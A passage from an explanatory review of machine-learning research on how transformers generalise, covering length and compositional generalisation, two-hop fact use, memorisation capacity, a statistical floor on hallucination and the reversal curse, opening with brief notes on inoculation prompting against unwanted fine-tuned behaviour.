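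Changing what the training examples imply can also work. In inoculation prompting, developers add to the examples an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, so that the examples are weaker evidence of how to behave when the instruction is absent. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a drop in the unwanted behaviour from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini, although suitable prompts could still bring much of it back. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that models generalise a desired behaviour better when the training data also give the reason for it.

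Nadaf intervened more directly by blocking the shared directions. The model then stopped giving misaligned answers on other topics, but it also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. At least in that model, the method did not replace the broad rule with a narrow one.

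## Applying a learned rule to longer inputs and new combinations

Two rules can give the same output on every short input but differ on longer ones, so long inputs are a simple test of which rule a network has learned. Success on inputs longer than any in the training data is called length generalisation. Results are mixed even in school arithmetic. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 finding by Nogueira and colleagues that models with up to 3 billion weights could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers carried over to 60-digit ones, but past a certain point extra examples made little difference.

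A network may also fail at compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts. It may have learned the parts only in the places and combinations in which they occurred in its training data.

### Positions, distances and precision

Many transformers learn a separate list of numbers for each position in the input and add it to the token there. If no training input has more than 40 tokens, the numbers for position 41 keep their random starting values, as *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) explains. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) tested a remedy that adds a random number of up to 400 to all the positions in a training batch, so that short inputs also occupy late positions during training. It concludes that positions absent from training are a main obstacle to length generalisation. In *Randomized Positional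 Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023), a network trained with a related method on inputs of at most 40 tokens did well on inputs of 41 to 500 tokens. It reached that performance much sooner than an ordinary network trained on inputs of up to 500 tokens.

A model can also be trained without explicit position encodings. In a language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If it attends to them all equally, a start marker gets a tenth of the weight at position 10 and a twentieth at position 20, so the network can compute positions from that weight. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) found that models without explicit encodings extended to longer inputs better than models with the common ones.

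Unseen positions explain only part of the failure. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) kept the input at 256 tokens and changed only the distance between related tokens. They trained networks to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. All the networks did well within that range and worse outside it, although they had seen every position in training. The network without a position encoding again did best, and RoPE, the encoding that many large language models use, did worst. Training on a wider range of delays improved performance on unseen delays, but the improvement was less than proportional to the increase in range.

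Limited precision can also make a rule fail on long inputs. Suppose attention has to pick out one token among n, and gives it a score s while all the others score 0. Its share of the attention is

eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1)

With a score of s = 5, the right token gets 89% of the attention among 20 tokens but only 13% among 1,000. A higher score would help, but training does little to raise it if 89% is enough for every training input. Rounding has a similar effect. To tell whether a string has more 1s than 0s, a network can average the bits and compare the result with one half. If it rounds the average to two decimal places, 6 ones out of 11 give 0.55 and 5 give 0.45, but 51 out of 101 and 50 out of 101 both give 0.50, so the network cannot carry out the rule on long strings even though the rule is correct.

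### Short programs for transformers

Transformers do extend some tasks far beyond their training lengths. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained one to count from a given number a to a given number b, on sequences of up to 50 numbers. It then counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. A simple procedure does this at any length:

1. Find the most recent start marker and read a and b after it.
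2. If nothing has been written yet, write a. If the last number written was b, stop.
3. Otherwise, write the last number plus 1.

The same weights can carry out this procedure on 20 numbers or 100. To describe which procedures have this property, Zhou and colleagues used RASP, a programming language that Gail Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to match what a transformer computes. Each line of a RASP program works on a whole sequence. It either applies a function to every position separately or, like attention, computes a value for each position by averaging the values at selected earlier positions. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

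The original RASP is too permissive, since it allows calculations with position numbers that real transformers cannot perform. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version, RASP-L, and conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise in length if three conditions hold:

- One transformer can compute the right next token for inputs of every length.
- A short RASP-L program does so.
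- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and fails elsewhere.

This conjecture describes a simplicity bias, where a task is simple if a short program can solve it in RASP-L, a language suited to the transformer architecture. The conjecture matched most of the known results. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists counting, sorting and copying strings without repeated symbols among the tasks that have short programs and that transformers can perform on longer inputs than those they were trained on. Addition, parity and copying strings with repeated symbols have no known RASP-L program, and transformers trained on these tasks in the ordinary way do not generalize to longer inputs.

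The two copying tasks show why such a small change matters. To copy "d a c b", a network can look up the symbol it has just written and write the symbol after it in the original. In "d a c a b", two different symbols follow "a", so this method fails and the network has to keep track of its place. Designers can restore the easy method by putting a distinct label before each symbol. Zhou and colleagues obtained strong length generalisation on parity and addition from transformers trained from scratch by changing the format of inputs and written steps in similar ways.

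Abbe and colleagues doubt that a task is easy to learn just because a short program can solve it. They expect a large, randomly initialised transformer to mix many computations chaotically, at least until training finds a useful one to strengthen. Zhou and colleagues make a claim about prediction and do not say that trained weights resemble the program.

### From a conjecture to a theorem

A later language, C-RASP, made it possible to prove a version of the conjecture. Its programs count how many positions so far meet some condition, and compare the counts. For example, a string of brackets is balanced and nested at most four deep if the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones is between 0 and 4 at every position and 0 at the end. For "(()())" the differences are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0, so the string passes. The same comparisons work for a string of any length.

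*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved that an idealised learner, once trained on long enough inputs, generalises to longer ones on every task that has a C-RASP program. This learner fits all inputs up to the training length perfectly and selects for simple transformers in which interactions depend on relative rather than absolute position. Experiments mostly agree with the theorem about which tasks generalise to longer inputs, but the theorem does not show that gradient descent behaves like the idealised learner. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) identifies a retrieval task that no C-RASP program can solve, even using some position information. The task is difficult when a symbol occurs several times and only its last occurrence counts.

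### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem guarantees that some training length is enough, but it doesn't specify that length. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved in 2026 that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program, even for programs with only two layers. Their proof uses symbols in a string to represent the variables in a set of equations, and the number of times each symbol occurs is the value of its variable. A C-RASP program can accept exactly the strings whose counts solve the equations, so it rejects every string if the equations have no solution.

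The smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 in positive whole numbers is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A program for this equation rejects every string shorter than about two billion symbols, so on shorter strings it behaves exactly like a program that rejects everything. With a formula for the necessary training length, one could calculate how far to search for a solution to any polynomial equation in whole numbers, and so decide whether a solution exists. A 1970 proof showed that no algorithm can do this for all such equations, so there is no such formula.

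Real transformers calculate with a fixed number of digits, which limits what they can count. Yang and colleagues found that, for these transformers, training strings of length exponential in the size of the program are always enough, and that the hardest programs require strings that long. These results assume that the learner sees every string up to the given length and fits them all, so ordinary training may need longer strings. Simple tasks, however, can need far shorter ones than the hardest programs do.

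In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) asked how training length trades off against the number of examples. Suppose one rule accepts a string of a's and b's if it contains the 15-letter sequence a, b, a, b and so on, in order but possibly with other letters in between. A rival rule rejects every string. No string of 14 letters distinguishes the two rules, and only one of the 32,768 strings of 15 letters does. Among random strings of 20 letters, about one in 48 distinguishes them. At 30 letters the share is 57%, and further length adds little.

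Henry and colleagues proved bounds with this pattern for fixed-precision transformers. If the training strings are shorter than a certain length, the bounds give no guarantee, however many examples there are. Just above that length, the guarantee requires an enormous number of examples, but this number falls steeply as the strings get longer. For a fixed total amount of text, a model can therefore learn more from a few long strings than from many short ones, and their experiments with trained transformers supported this. The bounds apply to learners that pick at random among the weights that fit the data, or that pick any such weights, so they also do not account for the path gradient descent takes.

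### Written steps over long traces

Writing out intermediate steps seems to get around these limits. Earlier theorems showed that a transformer with a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer, but they only proved that suitable weights exist. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked what happens if the learned rule must also work on chains longer than those in training.

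When the set of symbols is fixed, a chain of thought that C-RASP can describe provably solves only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers and gates that can compute majority votes. Transformers that write no intermediate steps are also limited to this class. It includes parity but is believed not to include evaluating logical formulas with nested brackets. The extra power that written steps provide in theory is therefore not expected to remain when a model must also generalise reliably to longer inputs, at least for the idealised learner.

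A network simulating a Turing machine faces the same obstacles as in copying and retrieval. The machine reads and writes cells on a tape, so the network must find a given cell in its earlier text and then the last value written there. Kraus and colleagues remove both difficulties by changing the format. They give each cell its own label, called a signpost, and record only changes of value. The network can then work out a cell's current value by counting its changes instead of finding the most recent one. For example, if a cell starts at 0 and its recorded changes are "to 1, to 0, to 1", there is one more change to 1 than to 0, so the current value is 1.

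They proved that, with this format, the idealised learner can extend the simulation of any Turing machine to longer runs, and that the text grows only in proportion to the number of steps simulated. However, the number of available signposts must grow with the problem. In experiments, transformers trained from scratch on parity, logical formulas and permutations did not extend their written reasoning to longer problems, but they did better with the new formats. The same ideas, used in prompts, also improved the answers of three pretrained language models.

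### Looped transformers

Another approach is to run the same layers repeatedly, which gives the network more steps for longer problems without adding weights. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied two such looped transformers. One task gives a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, such as "mother, employer, birthplace". The networks were trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens, with only the final answers as targets.

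Both networks learned a computation that they reused on longer inputs. In one, a fixed position holds the current entity while attention moves along the list of relations, one per loop. When the researchers replaced that entity with one from a different question, the network applied the next relation to the replacement, even at steps beyond the training range. They also found a direction in the network's internal values that marks whether a relation has already been used. At step 14, making an unused relation look used cut that step's accuracy to 9.4%, and adding the direction back restored it to 93.8%.

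Both networks failed on much longer inputs. Their internal values became less reliable with each loop, and the networks rarely corrected a mistake. Even small error rates add up over many steps. With 99% accuracy per step, every step is correct 82% of the time in a 20-step run, but only 13% of the time in a 200-step run.

Correct answers on longer inputs also did not guarantee that the network had followed every step. In another task, each new state is the previous state multiplied by a given number, plus 1, modulo a constant. If the given number is 0, the new state is 1 regardless of the previous state, so a network can skip all the earlier steps. Liang and colleagues found that both networks could exploit structure in the tasks to reach correct answers without consistently representing the intermediate states.

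### Two ways to sort

Even with the same architecture and training data, the starting weights can determine whether a network learns a rule that works on longer inputs. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers. All of them reached perfect accuracy. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some of the networks still sorted perfectly and the others failed almost completely. Only the networks that needed both layers could sort much longer lists.

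The difference lies in how the networks handle numbers that are close together. Sixteen random numbers between 1 and 512 are about 30 apart on average, 256 numbers are about 2 apart, and all 512 are exactly 1 apart. Small gaps are therefore rare in short lists but unavoidable in long ones. The one-layer solution spreads its attention over several nearby candidates and fails on consecutive numbers, even in a short list. In the two-layer solution, the first layer mostly deals with small gaps and the second with large ones. The first layer also seems to give the second an upper limit for the next number, which narrows the search.

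Here the more complicated solution generalised better, which counts against a general preference for simple solutions. But when the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the one-layer solutions generalised better. Gatmiry and colleagues could steer training towards either sorting method by changing the relative size of the starting weights in different layers. A test on 16 consecutive numbers would show which method a network has learned, but a test on lists of 16 random numbers does not.

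### New combinations of familiar commands

The modern study of compositional generalisation in networks began with SCAN, a set of simple commands that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018. A network has to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In the best-known test, the network sees "jump" only as a one-word command during training, but sees other verbs in many combinations. The networks of the time almost always failed on new commands such as "jump twice", which seemed to confirm Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematicity.

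In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported a remedy called meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a transformer on many small tasks, each with new meanings for its words, so that it had to learn how to combine words rather than what particular words mean. This training let it solve the "jump" test and match people's performance on made-up instructions, but it still failed on commands that required longer outputs than it had seen.

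### When two fragments are interchangeable

SCAN leaves unclear which training examples are needed for which new combination. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, give an exact answer for one way of generalising. Suppose the output for three symbols a, b and c is

f₂(f₁(a, b), c)

Both functions are arbitrary tables. The learner receives only inputs and final outputs, not the value of f₁. The first four rows below are training examples.

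| Input | Output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, p | 7 | Observed |
| C, D, p | 7 | Observed |
| A, B, q | 3 | Observed |
| E, F, r | 7 | Observed |
| C, D, q | 3 | "C, D" behaved like "A, B" |
| E, F, q | Unknown | "E, F" has no shared context with another pair |

The pairs "A, B" and "C, D" gave the same output when followed by p. If f₁ has the same value for both, they are interchangeable, so the output for "C, D, q" must be 3. The pair "E, F" also gave a 7, but only with r, which appears in no other example, so nothing connects "E, F" with the other pairs and its output with q could be anything.

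Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally equivalent if they have occurred in at least k shared contexts and gave the same output in each. An unseen input is covered if a chain of swaps of equivalent fragments connects it to a training example. With k = 1, as in the table, the evidence for equivalence is weak. If there are 50 symbols and the tables are random, two pairs with different values of f₁ agree in one context with probability 1/50 and in three contexts with probability 1/125,000.

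In the experiments, transformers behaved much like a learner that weighs this evidence. With 50 symbols and 10,000 training examples, accuracy rose quickly on inputs that were covered even for high k and slowly on those with little support. On inputs outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long training went on. No learner could do better on those inputs, because the table's entries are random, but the slow progress on weakly supported inputs is due to the networks. The number of examples needed for perfect accuracy grew with the number of symbols at the rate a theorem predicted, and the growth was the same for models with 68 million and 1.5 billion weights.

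If b also affects the second step directly, two pairs with the same value of f₁ may give different outputs because their b's differ. In this case, the networks no longer formed a single representation of the intermediate value, and they generalised worse. Training on written steps reduced the amount of data needed but did not solve this problem unless the examples included nearly every combination.

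Random tables are designed to rule out ways of generalising other than swapping observed fragments. Addition, for example, allows another way because it gives the same result in either order, and a network that has learned this can answer questions it could not answer by swapping fragments.

### Facts that work only as a first step

The same logic applies to two-hop questions, which combine two facts. Suppose Ann's mother is Beth and Beth's employer is Carl. To answer "Who employs Ann's mother?" without writing out intermediate steps, a model has to identify Beth internally and then look up her employer.

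In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on made-up facts and two-hop questions. The models first memorised their training data, then learned to answer new questions whose two facts had each appeared in other two-hop questions. Much later, they could also answer questions whose first step used a fact they had seen only on its own, but they never learned to use such a fact as the second step.

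To find out what was missing, the researchers removed certain facts from the second step of every training question but kept them in the first. In the example, the model might see "Who is the brother of Beth's employer?" but never a question that first identifies Beth and then asks for her employer. The model consistently failed on questions that needed these facts in the second step, but did no worse on other questions. It still failed when the training data also stated the facts separately. When a fact appeared more often as a second step in training, the model learned to use it there earlier.

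In the lookup problem's terms, each fact used as a second step is an entry in the table for f₂. Stating the fact on its own seems to fill in an entry somewhere else. Ye and colleagues found the intermediate person represented in the network's middle layers, so the second lookup must happen in later layers. A plausible explanation is that a fact stored for use in earlier layers is not available there.

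*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found the same asymmetry and supports this explanation. Models did better when they represented the same entity in the same way at different stages of the computation. A looped architecture that also aligned these representations across layers generalised reliably, presumably because it could then use the same stored facts for both steps.

Making models larger and training them on more text has brought only slow progress on questions of this kind. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of text. The prompt contained the birth years of three people, followed by statements that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The models then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years is right a third of the time.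 Only the largest transformers reached about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. Leading models are trained on far more text, so they may do better. They can also write down the intermediate person, which turns one two-hop question into two simple ones.

### Equivalent sequences and familiar positions

Studies of composition have often contradicted one another, with some finding near-perfect results and others total failure. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) traced much of this disagreement to how researchers choose test cases. They trained transformers to read a list of functions and a string of letters, then output the result of applying the functions in order. They trained "direct" models only on the final results, and "step-by-step" models on the intermediate strings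 as well.

Different lists of functions can be equivalent. For example, one function in the study returns the most frequent letter of a string and another sorts the letters, and applying them in either order gives the same result. A model that has seen one order can therefore answer for the other without combining the functions. Pruthi and colleagues varied how many test lists had an equivalent list in the training data.

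| Functions | Equivalents in training | Accuracy of direct models on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| Random one-to-one letter substitutions | None | 0% |
| The same, with steps that do nothing | Many | Near-perfect |
| Sorting, filtering and similar operations | None | 4% |
| Sorting, filtering and similar operations | For every test list | 70% |

The 4% accuracy depends on counting two lists as equivalent if they agree on even 1% of inputs. When the researchers counted lists as equivalent only if they agreed on 95% of inputs, accuracy without equivalents was 84%. They attribute the higher accuracy to partial matches that the 95% test did not remove. A direct model can thus do well on a function nearly the same as one it has learned, but not on an entirely new one.

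The training data for letter substitutions contain enough evidence, in principle, to work out most of the missing pairs, so missing information does not explain the 0%. Two different substitutions can turn two different letters into the same one, and the results then match under every second substitution that the training data pair with both. Chang and colleagues describe this kind of evidence. With only six substitutions, though, each equivalence can appear in only a handful of contexts, and the direct models did not use this evidence.

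Step-by-step models were near-perfect on all new lists of the same length, with or without equivalents, so they could handle new combined functions. Like the direct models, however, they depended on how often each function appeared in each position and next to every other function during training, which Pruthi and colleagues call module coverage. If sorting rarely comes first in training but often does in the test, accuracy falls, and it falls further as the mismatch grows.

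Equivalent examples also helped a pretrained model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, predict the output of short programs. Fine-tuning on other programs that compute the same function raised its accuracy substantially, while fine-tuning on programs that compute different functions helped very little. Pruthi and colleagues caution that they could not control the structure of these real programs the way they had controlled the artificial lists.

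### Scale and varied data

However, Florian Redhardt and colleagues reported in 2025 that using more data and a larger model can be enough for compositional generalisation, provided that the training tasks cover the space of possible tasks well. This is consistent with the failures above, most of which persist in larger models when the relevant combinations are missing from the training data.

Earlier studies found that transformers handle familiar sentence structures with new words better than they handle new structures. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, suspected that this was because the datasets in those studies contained many different words but few different structures. When they varied the number of each, generalisation improved with diversity to the same extent for words and for structures. The weakness with new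 structures may therefore come from the datasets rather than the architecture.

*CompoWorld* (2026) compared two versions of a language model agent, one trained on 1,000 recorded attempts at tasks in single environments and the other on 1,000 attempts at tasks that combined several environments. The version trained on combined tasks scored higher on all four tests, with 33.3 against 12.8 on one and 17.5 against 9.6 on another. Training on single environments sometimes left the model slightly worse than no extra training. The combined tasks were also more complex, so the gain may not come from composition alone.

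In *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026), by contrast, a network did poorly on new rules although it received a correct description of them. It could recombine whole rules it had trained on, but failed on a new rule if it had seen the rule's components only separately, never together. On such rules it was less accurate than a network that received no description and had to infer the rules from the puzzle. A likely reason is that the descriptions had always been enough in training, so the network with descriptions never learned to work anything out from the puzzle.

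### When seeing more makes learning worse

Varied training data rule out wrong rules. Giving the learner more to look at can have the opposite effect. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compared two ways of solving a problem that contains smaller problems, such as

add(square(double(2)), 1)

with all results reduced to their last digit. Doubling gives 4, squaring gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model writes all of this into one growing text and can see everything it has written. A recursive language model opens a separate, empty context for each subproblem and passes only the answer back.

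A transformer with access to the whole text can imitate the recursive one with little extra machinery, by ignoring everything outside the current subproblem. Both were almost always right on new problems like those in training, but their accuracy differed on problems with longer solutions. The lengths below are multiples of the length of the longest training solution, about 600 tokens.

| Length of the solution | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
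|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The whole text contains patterns that happen to predict the answer in training, some of which the researchers planted deliberately. In one test, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer during training. When the researchers broke this link, the chain-of-thought model still copied the value 93% of the time and was right 7% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to the value when producing its answer, was right 87% of the time.

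Yang and colleagues explain this with description length. Suppose the shortest rule that fits the training data and uses the whole text is shorter than any fitting rule that uses only the current subproblem. They prove that this whole-text rule must then fail on some subproblem it got right in training, once that subproblem appears without the text around it. They summarize this by saying that coverage can hurt, where coverage means how much the learner can see and which rules it can express. Wider coverage in this sense makes a wrong rule easier to learn. Widening the coverage of the training data is different, because it can break the coincidences that such a rule depends on.

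The recursive model's advantage depends on someone marking where each subproblem begins and ends in its training data. For ordinary text or an unsolved problem, nobody may know the right division. Hiding the surrounding text also helps only when the subproblems themselves are familiar. The recursive model's accuracy dropped to 76% on the longest solutions, where some of the subproblems were longer than any it had trained on.

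## Which facts are stored, forgotten or inferred

Each arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's date of birth, takes up its own space in a network's weights, unlike answers that follow from a rule. Researchers measure this space in bits. One bit is enough to store the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

### How many bits a weight holds

In a 2024 part of their series *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained transformers on biographies of invented people. They drew each person's details at random from 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and two pronouns, so the details of one person contain

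log₂ 67,200 + log₂ 200 + log₂ 300 + log₂ 100 + log₂ 263 + log₂ 2 ≈ 48 bits

The biographies also gave a city of work, which adds no information because the employer determines it. Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must hold, then divided by the number of weights. Once a model had seen every fact 1,000 times, the result was about 2 bits per weight across a wide range of sizes and shapes. With another 14 bits per person for the name, a million weights have room for about 33,000 such people.

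*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure for data that follow no rule. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a set of 2,048, so it contained 11 bits per token, or 704 in total. For example, a trained model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 leaves 2 bits per token unknown, so it has memorised the other 9, or 576 per string. As the dataset grew, the total that a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

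The gap probably comes from how the researchers trained their models and what they counted. Morris and colleagues repeated each string in identical form and counted every partial reduction in uncertainty, while Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording and counted only the facts. Morris's models also trained for much longer. With a million steps and 2,048 strings per step, each string in a set of 36,000 appears about 57,000 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris's method to random labels, using another family of transformers, and found only about 0.78 bits per weight. In all these experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, but the number of bits per weight depended on the set-up.

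Extra numerical precision adds little capacity. Morris and colleagues' models held 3.51 bits per weight with 16-bit arithmetic and 3.83 with 32-bit arithmetic. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained weights to 8 bits without losing facts, but rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. They estimate that a well-trained model with 7 billion weights could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much less optimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take about 1 trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

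Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorised passages until they were full. Performance on new text began to improve only when the dataset contained more information than the model could store, perhaps because the model then had to save room by using shared patterns. With very large datasets, the models completed passages from the training data hardly more often than passages they had never seen, so a correct completion doesn't prove that a model stored the passage.

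### Stored but out of reach

A model can also store a fact but fail to answer questions about it. In a 2023 paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a model on one biography for each of 100,000 invented people, which it learned to reproduce almost perfectly. After they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people, it answered 9.7% of questions about the other half correctly. Neither larger models nor longer training solved the problem. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when the pretraining data contained five biographies of each person, with different wording and sentence order.

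To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to read each fact off the model's internal values at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifiers identified the employer about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences, which are missing from a question that contains only the person's name. Birth dates, which always came straight after the name, were easier to retrieve, with 33% accuracy. When the sentences were shuffled, the name was the only dependable cue, and the classifiers could read all the facts almost as soon as it appeared.

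Training on varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one biography. A possible explanation, offered by Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, is that models learn ways of retrieving facts separately from the facts. They first trained one small language model on statements such as "The capital of A is B" and another on the same facts in five formats. They then trained both models identically on new capitals, all written as statements. Both could complete the statements. But when the prompt was a list entry, such as "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the model first trained on statements alone got 0% right and the other got 97.7%.

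Earlier training on wrong capitals in a format with a colon still raised accuracy on the list entries to 63.9%, and training on currencies raised it to 90%. Replacing the failing model's internal values just before the answer with those from a successful prompt raised its accuracy from 0% to 96.3%, so it had stored the new capitals too. However, the skill did not transfer to every format. Five-format training achieved only 22.7% accuracy on "X capital:".

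A model may be able to recall a fact but not use it in a simple calculation unless it writes the fact down first. In another part of *Physics of Language Models*, a model could give everyone's birth month but could not learn to say whether the month's number was even, despite 25,000 training examples. It succeeded when it wrote down the month first. GPT-4 showed similar weaknesses in 2023 and 2024, although it could tell whether the sum of two numbers in the prompt was even without writing out the sum.

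### Rare facts

In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues measured how recall depends on repetition. For each of a large set of trivia questions, they counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about a quarter of the questions that had around ten relevant documents, and more than half of those that had around 10,000. Questions about common facts might be easier for other reasons, so the researchers also retrained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents, and its accuracy on the affected questions fell.

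Later experiments with invented facts completely separate the effect of repetition from that of difficulty. When *Physics of Language Models* reduced the number of exposures to each fact from 1,000 to 100, storage capacity fell from 2 bits per weight to 1. Capacity fell much further when seven-eighths of the training text was junk.

| Times each useful fact appeared | Reduction in capacity for useful facts due to junk |
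|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold |
| 300 | 3-fold |
| 600 | 1.5-fold |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold |

Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold. In real data, a web address such as wikipedia.org could serve as this marker. The number of documents containing a fact therefore does not predict recall on its own, because a fact that appears a hundred times may be kept or lost depending on what surrounds it.

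### A floor on errors

For facts that appear only once, there is also a statistical limit that more capacity would not remove. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern, so that knowing some of them says nothing about the rest. Suppose the training data contain N statements of birthdays, and a share s of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate on such questions satisfies

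error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if rescaling the probabilities could correct a mismatch, it would also lower the loss.

If 20 million of 100 million statements concern people who appear only once, the bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, so a calibrated model gives a false birthday at least 18% of the time. With a million statements and the same share, the bound drops to about 8%.

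We can derive the 20% by removing one statement at random from the data. There is a 20% chance that the person it describes appears nowhere else, in which case the remaining data contain no information about that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source relates to the full data in almost the same way as the removed statement relates to the rest, so about 20% of new statements concern people missing from the data. A model that imitates the text will give a date for these people as often as the text does, and the date will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

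*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proved an earlier version of the theorem, gave no statistical reason for errors on facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, or on systematic facts such as sums. BLOOM's errors on questions with ten relevant documents must therefore have other causes, such as limited capacity or too little training.

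The floor applies to models that imitate their training text. A model that outputs "I don't know" when asked about anyone missing from its data avoids these errors, but it matches the text less well. Training after pretraining can move a model in that direction. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that deliberately shifting probability towards well-learned facts also reduced false statements.

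Whether training encourages abstention depends on the scoring. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 1/365 chance of being right still beats "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for wrong answers, where t is a stated confidence threshold. An answer that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

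A guess scores above zero on average only if its probability of being correct, p, is greater than the confidence threshold, t. With t = 1/2, a wrong answer loses one point, and guessing an unknown birthday scores −0.99 on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining.

### Why learning "A is B" does not teach "B is A"

A model may also be able to recall a fact in only one direction. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned language models on invented facts that always named a person before describing them. Given the description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. The researchers called this the reversal curse. They found a similar gap with real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the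 time.

"A is B" is shorthand for any fact with a valid inverse, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. From "Alice's husband is Bob", for example, it follows that Bob's wife is Alice. For this sentence, the next-word loss includes the term

−log p(Bob | "Alice's husband is")

It has no term for the probability of "Alice" after "Bob's wife is". Learning the first could still raise the second if both depended on the same weights, but they don't have to. For example, a minimal model could give each name x two lists of numbers, v(x) for x as an input and u(x) for x as a possible answer. The score of answer y after input x is the dot product u(y) · v(x), and higher scores mean higher probabilities.

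A gradient step on the sentence pulls u(Bob) and v(Alice) together and pushes the answer lists of other names slightly away from v(Alice). The answer to the reverse question depends on u(Alice) · v(Bob). Bob was never an input, so v(Bob) does not change, and nothing pulls u(Alice) towards it. The two scores share no weights, so their similarity g in Domingos's formula is zero.

If the model used a single list for both roles, it would learn both directions at once, but it would also treat "Alice's boss is Bob" as evidence that Bob's boss is Alice. Real transformers share many weights between the two directions, so the derivation shows only that minimizing the loss does not require learning the reverse. *Physics of Language Models* reports that accuracy on reversed questions stayed near zero for every model size and training method tested, unless the training data also included the facts in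 reverse.

Several recent remedies change the data or the loss. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds sentences that link a name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". In the minimal model, these would bring each name's two lists closer together. After training with these sentences, a model with a billion weights answered 50% of reversed questions, up from almost none.

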